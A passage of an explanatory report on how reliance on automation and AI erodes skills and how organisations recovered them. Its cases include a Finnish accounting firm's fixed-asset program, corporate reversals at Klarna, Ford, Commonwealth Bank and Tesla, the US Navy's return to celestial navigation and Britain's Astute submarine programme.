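The program handled fixed assets, which are things a company owns and uses for years, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its life, and Finnish companies can use one method in their accounts and another for tax. If a client buys a machine for €100,000, for example, it might write off €10,000 a year in its accounts but a quarter of the remaining value each year for tax. After two years the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax, and somebody has to record the €23,750 difference. A client may own thousands of assets, and if nobody records the differences for several years, it is hard to work out where a mismatch began. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

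Until 2008, the firm's accountants did much of this work by hand. With the new program, they entered what an asset had cost and how to write it off. The program calculated both sets of figures, recorded the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) explains in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

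### From checking to trusting

The firm took some precautions against losing the skill. It appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on what they had learned. Accountants could also press a key to see how the program had reached a figure.

But the program was almost never wrong, and the accountants gradually stopped using these safeguards. Sue, the longest-serving accountant doing this work (the researchers changed all the names), said she didn't have to think about anything because the reports came out ready. Amy stopped listening in training sessions, since the program would apply any new tax rule for her. When the tax office asked about a report, Mary copied the answer the program supplied.

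The accountants had given up what Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors call "mindful conduction", which means following the steps of a task, keeping up with the knowledge it requires and checking the results. They were still legally responsible for the reports, and in extreme cases an accountant can go to prison for misconduct in tax reporting. Even that risk did not keep them in practice, because they had no reason to expect trouble from the program.

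### Why workers, managers and the firm relied on it more

The study explains the loss with a diagram of feedback loops. A worker can make a burdensome task easier in two ways. She can do it attentively, which is slow at first but builds her skill, or she can hand it to the program, which helps at once. But relying on the program makes her complacent and less attentive, so her skill fades and she relies on the program even more.

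The managers' decisions created a second feedback loop. The program freed accountants for other work, so the firm got more done with the same staff. Managers saw better results and no complaints, so they had no business reason to pay for practice. They encouraged most accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they never tested whether anyone could still do the work by hand. John, the team leader, said the firm had not recognised the danger while the program was running.

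The interviews support some parts of this diagram better than others. Several people said that trusting the program led them to pay less attention and understand less. There is little evidence that lost skill then made them delegate more, because the program was already doing nearly the whole task. After the firm removed it, the accountants pleaded for similar features in the new system. That fits the loop, but skilled accountants might have asked for the same thing because the work was tedious. The diagram has no numbers, so it can't show how much worse the program would have had to become before the accountants chose to give it up.

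### How a working program hid the loss

The firm, its clients and the tax office all judged the accountants by reports that the program generated. An expert and someone who barely understood fixed assets would therefore have submitted the same form. Before 2008, the tax office had often found errors and asked questions, which showed the accountants what they had misunderstood. The program eliminated most of these errors, so the accountants lost their main source of feedback.

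The accountants also had little reason to notice the loss. The knowledge still seemed available, since the program contained it and could explain it on request. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that this explanation feature made people more willing to rely on the program, even though they rarely used it. With a less reliable program, they would occasionally have had to work something out by hand, and might have discovered how much they had forgotten.

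Unlike the hospitals in the colonoscopy studies, the firm had no earlier record of unaided results that could have revealed a decline.

In *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, the technology journalist Athow (2025) asked Penttinen why companies do not treat skill loss as urgent. Penttinen answered that a fully automated process causes no problems as long as the system works, and that this firm's system had been in a way "too perfect".

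### The missing figures

The managers removed the program because they wanted one central accounting system in place of several, not for any reason to do with skill. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The managers did not realise how much the old program did and, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, they expected fixed-asset accountants to manage without it.

The accountants could not give proper warning, because they no longer knew everything the program did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper on the same firm, quotes Amy as saying, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically." The function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures had seemed to be a "luxury feature", so the firm left it out of the new system.

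According to the 2018 paper, nobody recorded those differences for two years after the change, though Sue remembered noticing after one. The tax office and clients then began to ask why balance sheets did not match. The accountants could not correct the figures, so the firm hired consultants from the program's maker, who traced the differences and produced new tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

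The skill loss had therefore stayed hidden even after the program was gone. An accountant who has forgotten that a step exists will send the report without it, rather than getting stuck as they would if they remembered the step but not how to do it.

### What the accountants relearned, and from whom

The accountants had to relearn how to calculate depreciation in a spreadsheet, record the differences, complete the tax reports and check the results. They could still open old client files in the program, so they copied its reports into Excel and worked backwards to see how it had calculated each figure. This was enough for the simpler cases. They also read the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and solved example cases together in workshops. The firm sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which it now made compulsory, and had them write their own manuals.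 For the hardest cases, it paid the program's maker for advice.

The accountants recovered slowly and were still struggling in November 2016, about one to two years after the removal. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report a "clear upward trend" in skill by the middle of 2017. Mary said that as the team improved, the process became clearer and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. The study gives no date by which the accountants had fully recovered, although the interviews continued until 2020. Recovery may have been slow partly because companies file tax returns once a year, which gives an accountant few chances to practise a whole reporting cycle.

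Neither paper reports what the recovery cost. The firm paid for consultants, courses and many hours of study, and it risked losing clients. Some of the extra work, however, came from doing without the program rather than from relearning. Sue had mostly done ordinary accounting before the removal, but afterwards she spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. Even a fully practised accountant would have needed longer by hand than with the program. The papers do not separate the switching cost of relearning, which the firm pays once, from the slower work, which continues for as long as the firm does without the program.

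The papers also don't show how much skill the accountants regained. The researchers planned to ask them whether they knew as much as they had before the program arrived, but neither paper reports an answer, and nobody tested them. The key user, who knew most about the program and the rules behind it, left soon after the removal, and that knowledge was lost to the firm. Amy had never done this work by hand before the program arrived, so she was learning much of it for the first time.

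### How much one case can show

The researchers found this firm because something had gone wrong there. Penttinen told Athow that companies are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. A firm that removed similar software without trouble would have given them little to study, so the case can't show how often automation causes this much harm. The recovery is somewhat more informative, because the researchers chose the firm for losing skill, not for regaining it. Still, a firm that had lost its clients or closed would have been even less likely to let them in.

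The evidence about the loss comes from memory, because interviews began after the removal. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and most of them had wanted to keep the program, which might have coloured their accounts. The 2018 paper reports that the firm had used the program for over a decade, but the 2023 study gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

Some of the trouble would have happened even if nobody had lost any skill. The firm had moved to a system that lacked an important function, its expert had left, and the accountants suddenly had far more manual work. The researchers later showed their diagram to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. Their response suggests the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the disruption came from lost skill. The 2018 paper proposes a better test, which would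 compare firms that dropped a piece of software with firms that kept using the same software.

### What carries over to AI

Current AI systems could make skill loss either easier or harder to deal with than this program did. They make kinds of mistakes that a rule-based program does not, and a user who keeps finding errors has a reason to stay alert. As errors become rarer, that reason weakens and the loss becomes easier to miss. Recovery could also be harder. The accountants could reconstruct the program's fixed rules from old reports and check them against the law, but the insurance assessors in the earlier example could not reconstruct an AI system's judgement of a storm-damage claim in the same way, though they could study old claims that experienced colleagues had decided.

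Ruissalo pointed out to Athow that a company can run into trouble even if it keeps its AI. An instruction that has long produced accurate financial information may stop working when the supplier changes the model, and staff who have only reused it may not notice. He also worried about junior employees, who learn less on the job if they mostly evaluate AI output.

The researchers' general advice is that people stay mentally engaged with work they automate. Rinta-Kahila advises users to pay attention to what a system is doing, keep their own knowledge up to date and question results that look fine. This is sensible but hard to sustain, like the closer monitoring suggested for pilots. The accounting firm's staff had an expert, training sessions and a program with built-in explanations, and they ignored much of this help.

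Measures that require people to do something seem more promising. Penttinen and Ruissalo suggest checkpoints at which employees must show that they understand what the system did, audits in which they justify its output, and workshops or training environments where they work on difficult cases without automation. An accountant who had to prepare one client's report by hand each year would have discovered the recording of differences long before 2015. However, the 2023 study left the question of whether any of these measures works to future research. Each also takes time that automation was meant to save, and Penttinen admits that it is hard to decide which skills are worth keeping.

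### Did the firm go back?

The accountants went back to working by hand because they had to, so the case is evidence about a forced withdrawal of automation rather than a voluntary return to manual work. In the first months they wanted the automation restored, and they would probably have returned to it if they could. Their managers refused because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves. This kept the accountants practising through the period when, in Lambiotte's model, a person working without AI is most likely to give up.

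The accountants' team had lost much of the skill, but they also had help from the program's maker, the Chamber of Commerce and other accountants, who still had it. Recovery would have been harder if the whole profession had stopped doing the work by hand.

As the accountants' skills improved, the firm tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the work in the new system. John valued the team's better understanding, because its members would now notice if a number looked wrong, but he thought profit margins were too thin for so much manual work. The firm still wanted automation after its staff had relearned much of what they had lost, which suggests that it had relied on the old program largely to save time. Recovery was difficult but well under way after about two years, so the case does not show that delegation was irreversible. However, the researchers did not establish whether the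 accountants ever regained all their former skill.

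## Companies that replaced staff with AI and hired again

The accounting firm's managers switched off a working program that their staff would rather have kept. At Klarna, Ford and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, managers turned back to people because handing work to AI had gone less well than they expected. Journalists call this the "AI boomerang", but none of these three cases quite fits the story they often tell, in which a company dismisses its staff, regrets it and rehires them.

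### Klarna's chatbot and its outsourced agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, began using a customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology at the start of 2024. In a press release that February, Klarna (2024) claimed that the chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all customer-service chats. The company also said that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

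Those 700 agents worked for outside suppliers, not Klarna, according to its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. He said Klarna now needed a little more than 2,000 agents instead of 3,000. Klarna had dismissed about 800 of its own employees in 2022, but he said none of them worked in customer service. The trade publication CX Dive later reported that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. CX Dive may have meant the suppliers' agents, and it is unclear what happened to those agents.

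In May 2025, about 15 months after the launch, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with "lower quality". The evidence that quality fell is mixed. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot and found that it invented nothing, but recited documents and quickly passed him on to a person. But Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had not dropped.

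Klarna had only two new freelance agents when Siemiatkowski announced the change, Ivanova reports. They could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, and their pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. Siemiatkowski hoped that such freelancers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" at Klarna's suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna was therefore mostly planning to change who employed its human agents, and much of their work had never gone to AI. By February 2026, it was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers as part-time agents, according to Mitchell (2026), *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*.

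Meanwhile, the chatbot took on more work. In November 2025, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive points out that the company's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. But active users had grown by 32 per cent, so spending per user had fallen by about a tenth.

Klarna did not go back to hiring in the rest of the company either. It had about 7,000 employees in 2022 and about 3,000 in early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

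### Ford's 350 veteran engineers

Ford had come to rely on automated systems to find quality problems in its vehicles. Charles Poon, its head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly believed that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that some of Ford's most experienced engineers had also left before the company could build their knowledge into the automated systems. According to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*, the systems, which included 900 AI cameras, missed defects that experienced engineers caught.

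*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years. Only some of them were former Ford employees, though many headlines called this rehiring. Others came from Ford's suppliers or were existing employees it promoted, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs AI had replaced. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* also points out that Ford has not said it dismissed all 350 because of AI.

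These engineers run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs, train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses AI heavily. One system uses smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, and warns the operator of a fault before the part moves on. Rogelberg reports that the system runs in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras.

In 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power, up from tenth a year earlier. But in July 2025, about two years after it started hiring the engineers, Ford broke the record for the most recalls by a carmaker in one year, and in 2026 it still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs. Its quality could still be improving, because recalls and warranty repairs often involve cars built in earlier years. Ford credits the engineers, its AI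 tools and a change of culture for the improvement, but it has published nothing that separates their effects.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August, the union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

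Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. Split among 45 people, that is about nine calls a day each, or an hour and a half of work if a call takes ten minutes. A full-time agent normally spends much longer than that on the phone, though the bank may have had other reasons for the cuts or counted only part of what the bot did.

On 21 August, the bank cancelled the 45 job cuts. It told HRD, in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that it had not considered everything relevant to the business and that "the roles were not redundant". It apologised to the 45 employees for misjudging how many people it needed, and did not blame the bot. The employees could keep their current jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, so the bank was cancelling redundancies rather than rehiring people who had gone.

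### What the surveys count

The most widely quoted figure on such reversals comes from the staffing firm Robert Half, which surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers. IBTimes UK reports that 32 per cent said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of productivity gains from AI or automation, and had later rehired for that exact role. The Associated Press, in a report on the same survey carried by the Utah news outlet KSL, describes the rehiring more loosely, as being for "the same or similar roles".

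Of the managers who reported rehiring, 40 per cent said AI could not replace institutional knowledge or context, 38 per cent had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected, and 35 per cent had seen smaller productivity gains.

The 32 per cent is a share of managers, and it could be very different from the share of jobs or AI systems. Suppose 100 companies each cut 50 jobs because of AI, and 32 of them later rehire for one job each. A survey like Robert Half's would find that 32 per cent had reversed a cut, although only 32 of 5,000 jobs, or 0.6 per cent, had come back. The figure could also understate how often companies that cut jobs reverse those cuts. If only half of the managers worked at companies that had cut jobs because of AI, then 64 per cent of that half had reversed at least one cut. The 32 per cent does not include companies that used AI without cutting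 jobs, however well the AI worked.

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in 2025. It reported that 39 per cent had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55 per cent of those admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 21 per cent of the whole sample. But the survey measured regret, and executives who regretted their decisions may not have hired anyone back.

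SHL, which sells tests for choosing employees, is often cited alongside these two surveys. Lucy Beaumont, one of its executives, told the Associated Press that reversals are "happening in real time", but this is her impression, not a count. She also said companies sometimes keep quiet about reversals because shareholders had welcomed the cuts. If she is right, some reversals don't reach the news.

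IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports an even looser claim, credited to the broadcaster CNBC, that about half of companies that replaced employees with AI went through a costly reversal. That figure can't be compared with Robert Half's 32 per cent because it leaves out companies that never replaced anyone.

Robert Half earns money when companies hire, Orgvue when they plan their workforce more carefully, and SHL when they test candidates. All three benefit if employers believe that others cut jobs too hastily. AI suppliers have the opposite interest, and OpenAI published Klarna's early results on its website. Leggett pointed out that Klarna also had a reason to emphasise savings while it prepared to sell shares to the public. To measure how often companies reverse AI deployments, researchers would have to choose a sample of deployments at the start, follow it for several years and record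 how much work went back to people.

### Tesla's conveyor belts

Tesla went through a similar reversal before the current generation of AI. It started making its Model 3 car in 2017 in an unusually automated factory in California, and output fell far behind its targets. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told CBS that the company had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts because it did not work. He wrote the same week that "excessive automation" had been his mistake. Robots also struggled to pick up soft fibreglass mats and place them on battery packs. Tesla discovered that the cars did not need the mats and dropped the step.

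That June, the company added a much less automated assembly line in a large tent outside the factory, and by the end of the month it was making 5,000 Model 3s a week, a target it had missed for half a year.

Tesla could replace the automation with people without having to recover a lost skill, because the automation was less than a year old and the work was familiar. Carmakers everywhere still did much of their final assembly by hand, in short tasks that a new worker could learn quickly.

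Tesla also never intended to keep all of this work manual. It told shareholders in May 2018 that it had temporarily reduced automation and that full automation would eventually take over again. At its battery factory in Nevada, people worked on partly manual lines while Tesla's German subsidiary, Grohmann, built an automated line to replace those lines. Returning automated work to people, or de-automation, gave Tesla time to get the machines working.

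### Why these companies could bring people back

All of these companies could still find people who knew the work, so none had to train its first new experts without anyone to teach them. Commonwealth Bank's 45 employees were still in their jobs, and Klarna's suppliers still had more than 2,000 agents. Ford had waited longer and lost some of its experts, but it could recruit from its suppliers and its former staff.

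The failures were also easy to notice. Recalls appeared in Ford's accounts, and the bank's team leaders had to answer phones themselves. At the Finnish accounting firm, by contrast, the program hid the loss of skill for years. Customer service is somewhere in between, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot may never complain. Klarna's satisfaction scores did not show the problem that its chief executive later described.

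Commonwealth Bank's managers believed that calls were falling, but its staff knew how busy the phones were. The union gathered reports from staff and could take them to a tribunal. Without the union, the managers might have found their mistake only after the 45 people had left.

The companies could also return part of the work to people and still use AI. A chatbot can answer a question about a payment date and pass a disputed refund to a person. Ford's cameras can check whether a hose is attached, while an engineer decides whether the hose is in a sensible place. An employer can therefore correct its mistake cheaply by hiring a few people. However, a partial return makes a complete one less likely, because the AI still handles the simple cases that new customer service staff would otherwise learn from, much as coding assistants take over the work of junior programmers.

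### What it cost to go back

The cost of bringing people back varied greatly. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, before the 45 employees had left, so it didn't have to recruit or train anyone. Ford took three years to add its 350 engineers. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year, together they cost $70 million a year, about 1.5 per cent of what recalls were costing Ford in 2024. At that price, Ford had good reason to hire them even if they prevented only a small share of its recalls.

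Customer-service agents can't save their employer billions, so higher pay could matter more in customer service. Beaumont told the Associated Press that people invited back are asking for more money and want to know how AI will affect future staffing. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, suggests they ask for a one-year contract with a payout if the job ends early. If many employers agreed, replacing staff with AI again would cost more, and they would probably be slower to try it.

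Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said the bank's 45 affected employees had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Beaumont thinks trust is very hard to rebuild once an employer has replaced someone with AI. An employer that wants to rehire may then find that its former staff won't come back.

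Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, avoided much of this risk. Its chatbot handles about 47 per cent of customer enquiries, but *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that the company retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers instead of cutting about 8,500 jobs. If the chatbot failed, many of the people who used to answer those enquiries might still work for the company, though they would be out of practice.

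### Do these cases count against lock-in?

These cases count against the strongest version of the claim, that a company that hands work to AI can't take any of it back. Managers noticed problems, admitted them in public and hired people, even while competitors were adopting the same technology. Companies do feel pressure from competitors, though. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64 per cent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefit.

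Competition may even have pushed Klarna towards human support. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski expects everyone to get AI support because it is "cheap and simple", and human contact to become a premium service, just as handmade furniture became a premium product once factories made cheap furniture. This would be a form of crowding, but so far it is one executive's sales argument, and Klarna has acted on it only in a small way.

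The cases are much weaker evidence about whether lock-in develops later. All four companies had overestimated what automation could do and found out fairly soon. This resembles Lambiotte's simulation, in which people went back to unaided work after a short boost but not after a slightly longer one. We should therefore expect early reversals whether or not delegation eventually becomes hard to undo.

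The companies also brought people back only where AI or automation had fallen short of expectations, and kept the technology where it worked well. Nobody at Klarna proposed returning the chatbot's routine questions to people. That is sensible if the chatbot answers them well, but it means Klarna has not found out whether it could manage without the chatbot. A better test would be a company whose AI had worked well for years and then became too expensive or unavailable.

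By then, the company might have few people left who remembered the work. Siemiatkowski says about 20 per cent of Klarna's employees leave each year, and the company reduces its staff by not replacing them. At that rate, a department that hires nobody has about half of its original staff after three years and a third after five. Those who remain may not have done the work themselves since the AI arrived.

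## Celestial navigation and submarine building: recovering skills after a long lapse

Ford could hire veteran engineers because some were still working. After a lapse of ten or twenty years, most people who knew the work may have retired. The US Navy and Britain's submarine builders each let a skill decline for years and then tried to recover it.

Neither case involves AI, but the Navy did delegate a task to an automated system. It stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars because satellites and computers had taken over the work. The British lost submarine-building skills because their government ordered too few submarines to keep people in practice, not because machines replaced them. The submarine case is evidence about rebuilding expertise, but not about how delegation destroys it.

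### When the Navy stopped and restarted its lessons

In celestial navigation, a sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and a star or the sun, notes the exact time and consults printed tables. Each measurement places the ship on a large circle on the Earth's surface, and the ship is where two or three of these circles cross. The easiest case is the sun at noon. If the sun is directly above the equator that day and a sailor in the northern hemisphere measures it at 60 degrees above the horizon, the ship is at a latitude of 30 degrees. An error of a sixtieth of a degree shifts the result by one nautical mile. Reardon, who taught the subject at the US Naval Academy, says in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that even a skilled navigator may be several miles out, whereas GPS is accurate to within yards.

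The Navy dropped celestial navigation in stages. The officer-training dates below come mainly from the Navy's own account (Arneson 2015, *Charting a New Course*), and the fleet dates from HeraldNet.

| Who learned it | Lessons stopped | Lessons resumed |
|---|---|---|
| University students training as naval officers | 2000 | Trial courses by 2015 |
| Naval Academy students | 2006 | Summer 2015 |
| Ships' navigators and their assistants | 2006 | 2011 |
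| Enlisted sailors | 2006 | Curriculum still in preparation in 2015 |

New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) and Laursen's *US Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (2015) date the end of the Academy's classes to 1998 instead. Both dates could be right if the Academy cut most of the subject in 1998 and the rest in 2006, but none of these accounts explains the difference.

The Navy's reasons for bringing the lessons back also varied. A spokesman told NBC News, in *Naval Academy (Re)Turns to the Stars to Steer in a Digital Era*, that the 2011 decision followed a routine review of training. By 2015, officers were talking about cyber-attacks. Laursen reports that Ryan Rogers, who helped run the Academy's navigation department, told a newspaper that the Navy had given up celestial navigation "because computers are great" but had been left with no backup. Arneson points out that an electrical fault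 or a broken satellite is a more likely cause of failure than an attack. The head of the Navy ordered the return, and the Navy added the subject to its list of required skills for new officers to make it harder to cut later.

### Did the skill return, or only a course?

The Academy's new teaching took up three hours of a navigation course for third-year students, with slides, homework and tests based on a standard textbook. HeraldNet quotes Hogan, who thought that the classes taught the theory very well but that someone could spend a year just learning to use a sextant at sea. In KCUR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), an instructor asks his class who has ever found their position from the stars, and one student halfheartedly raises her hand.

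Nearly 600 students a year also saw the method used on summer training cruises. Arneson writes that they gained a practical understanding of its benefits, which is a weaker claim than saying they could use it themselves. The Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, went much further, with 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator.

The best evidence of real skill is a voyage in February 2022, when the assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California with its electronic navigation switched off. The voyage took five days according to *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025), or six according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. The crew could not use STELLA, a program that does the calculations after a sighting (The Daily Parker, *Navigating by the stars*, 2025). Cadets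 at the US Coast Guard Academy, by contrast, learn celestial navigation with STELLA, so they still delegate the arithmetic (U.S. Coast Guard Academy, *Getting Hands-On*).

The voyage shows that a navy can recover enough of the skill to cross an ocean. But Chlaupek was the ship's navigator, and O'Donnell, who sailed with her, was the lead navigation instructor from Newport. Both wanted to show that the method works, and they had time to prepare. A crew that lost GPS without warning and had no instructor on board might do much worse. O'Donnell and Chlaupek argue that all ships should make similar voyages, which suggests that most do not. The Navy had therefore restored the skill among some specialists, but most new officers had received little more than an introduction.

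### Who had kept the knowledge

The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its course, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* has nearly the same wording, so the two are probably one report. Arneson doesn't mention Tisch. The claim is credible, but neither the Times nor KSL describes the materials or reports that the Merchant Marine Academy lent teachers.

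The Naval Academy's instructors also reviewed lessons written by Vanderbilt astronomers while they prepared the course, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt astronomers help NROTC midshipmen learn celestial navigation* (2017). The Navy also had its own people who knew the method. It had been training ships' navigators again for four years, and an officer who took one of the Academy's last classes in 2006 would have been only about 30 in 2015. Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* reports that the ship's navigation department had kept teaching the method on the job after 2006, even though the Navy no longer inspected ships for it.

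Tisch's materials probably saved the Naval Academy some work, but it could have rebuilt a three-hour course without them. The Navy had stopped teaching celestial navigation for less than a decade, so it still had many people who had learned the skill when they were young.

### Britain's gap between submarine classes

Nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines come from one shipyard, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. In the 1980s and 1990s it built the four Vanguard boats, which carry nuclear missiles. The next class, Astute, consists of attack submarines, which hunt other vessels. *Learning from Experience* (2011), by the research organisation RAND, is the main account of what went wrong between the two classes. Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned the report, which draws on earlier reports and interviews with people who managed the work.

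The government put the gap between the Vanguard and Astute designs at 11 years, while RAND writes that almost 20 years had passed since Vanguard was designed. Designers were out of practice for much longer than welders, because the yard began assembling the last Vanguard in February 1993, finished it in 1999 and began assembling the first Astute in January 2001.

Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were skilled tradesmen, but many designers and engineers went too. Orders for surface ships kept some people employed, but these ships were much simpler and took up designers whom Astute needed. The ministry also cut its own experts because it expected private industry to manage the project better. It had posted about 50 people at Barrow to oversee the Vanguard boats but left only four there for Astute.

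The number of British firms making the heavy pressure vessels that hold the reactor also fell, from five to two and later to one, the House of Commons Defence Committee heard during its inquiry for *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*. The head of MacTaggart Scott, a small maker of submarine masts, told the committee that the company had run at a loss for three years to keep its design team together.

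Astute's designers planned to reuse much of the equipment from earlier boats and expected only four of the 13 major systems to need new designs, but ten did. This was partly because the submarine had grown and partly because suppliers no longer made the old parts. In August 2002, five years after signing the contract, the ministry and the builder found that the project was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

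### How much of the extra cost came from lost skill?

The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2015 and the Equipment Plan 2015 to 2025* (2015) compares the cost and delivery date the ministry approved for each boat with those forecast in 2015.

| Boats | Approved cost (£m) | Forecast cost (£m) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2,233 | 3,536 | 58 |
| 4 | 1,279 | 1,492 | 29 |
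| 5 | 1,464 | 1,420 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,579 | 1,533 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,642 | 1,640 | 0 |

The first three boats cost £1.3 billion more than the ministry had approved, an overrun of 58 per cent, partly because the original price was far too low. GEC Marconi, which won the contract, had never designed a submarine. The ministry bargained several hundred million pounds off its bid, and the reserve for unexpected problems fell from £451 million to £133 million. That cut equals about a quarter of the overrun. The losing bidder, VSEL, whose yard had built the earlier boats, had asked for more, partly because it expected higher costs from suppliers who had not made submarine equipment for years. The ministry thought VSEL was being too cautious.

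RAND also describes several mistakes that a fully staffed yard could have made. The contract paid for lengths of pipe and cable as workers installed them, so the yard installed some before the design was finished and later had to rip it out. New design software, which the ministry had expected to save money, needed far more adaptation than planned. The main design office was at the other end of England from the yard, and the yard changed owners three times in less than five years.

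Two increases in the contract price give a rough idea of how much of the extra cost came from lost skill. In 2003, the ministry added about £430 million, and BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard, absorbed about £250 million of the overrun itself. Lost skill, poor planning and the low original price all contributed to the overrun. In 2007, the price rose by a further £580 million because of inflation and mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule. More than half of the roughly £1 billion in these two increases was therefore not directly due to lost skill. Lost skill may still have contributed indirectly, because a project delayed by a shortage of experienced people goes through more years of inflation. RAND considers the gap a big contributor to Astute's problems, and the details support this, but they don't show how much the lost skill added to the cost.

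The better record of the later boats does not measure how much skill returned either. The ministry approved their budgets after it had learned what an Astute cost. Boat 5 had an approved cost of £1,464 million, compared with an average of £1,179 million for the first three after their overrun. Inflation explains some of the difference, but boats 5 to 7 kept to their budgets at least partly because the budgets were more realistic. They were also still years from completion in 2015, and in its assessment that March the ministry gave boats 4 to 7 its worst rating.

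Some later delay was deliberate. After postponing the replacement for the Vanguard boats, the government slowed down Astute so that Barrow would not run out of work again. DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy Faces Shortage of Attack Submarines*, citing the auditors, reports that the slowdown added £200 million and delayed each boat by an average of two years and four months. Britain therefore paid roughly £200 million to avoid a second gap, and had too few submarines in the meantime.

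### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003, the ministry asked Electric Boat, which had designed and built many of the US Navy's nuclear submarines, for help. About 100 of its experienced designers and managers joined the project. Around a dozen moved to Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They adapted the design software, produced detailed drawings and drew up the overall plan that the project had lacked. They also taught the yard's workers to stand sections of hull on end and fit much of the equipment before joining the sections. One Electric Boat employee eventually took charge of the whole project at Barrow.

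The first boat entered service in 2010, seven years after the Americans arrived. Industry and trade unions told the Defence Committee that Britain could re-establish a viable submarine industry only with Electric Boat's help. They were in a good position to judge, but during the same period the ministry also rewrote the contract and rebuilt its team at the yard to more than 30 people, while BAE's own designers gained experience. Electric Boat filled the largest gaps in the industry, but Britain had never lost the whole skill. It still had about 3,000 people at Barrow, a company that made reactors, and a dockyard that refuelled and repaired submarines, although the builders made little use of that dockyard's experience.

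Britain also needed an official arms-sales agreement with the United States to get this help. A country on worse terms with Washington could not have obtained one.

### Why one skill was easier to recover

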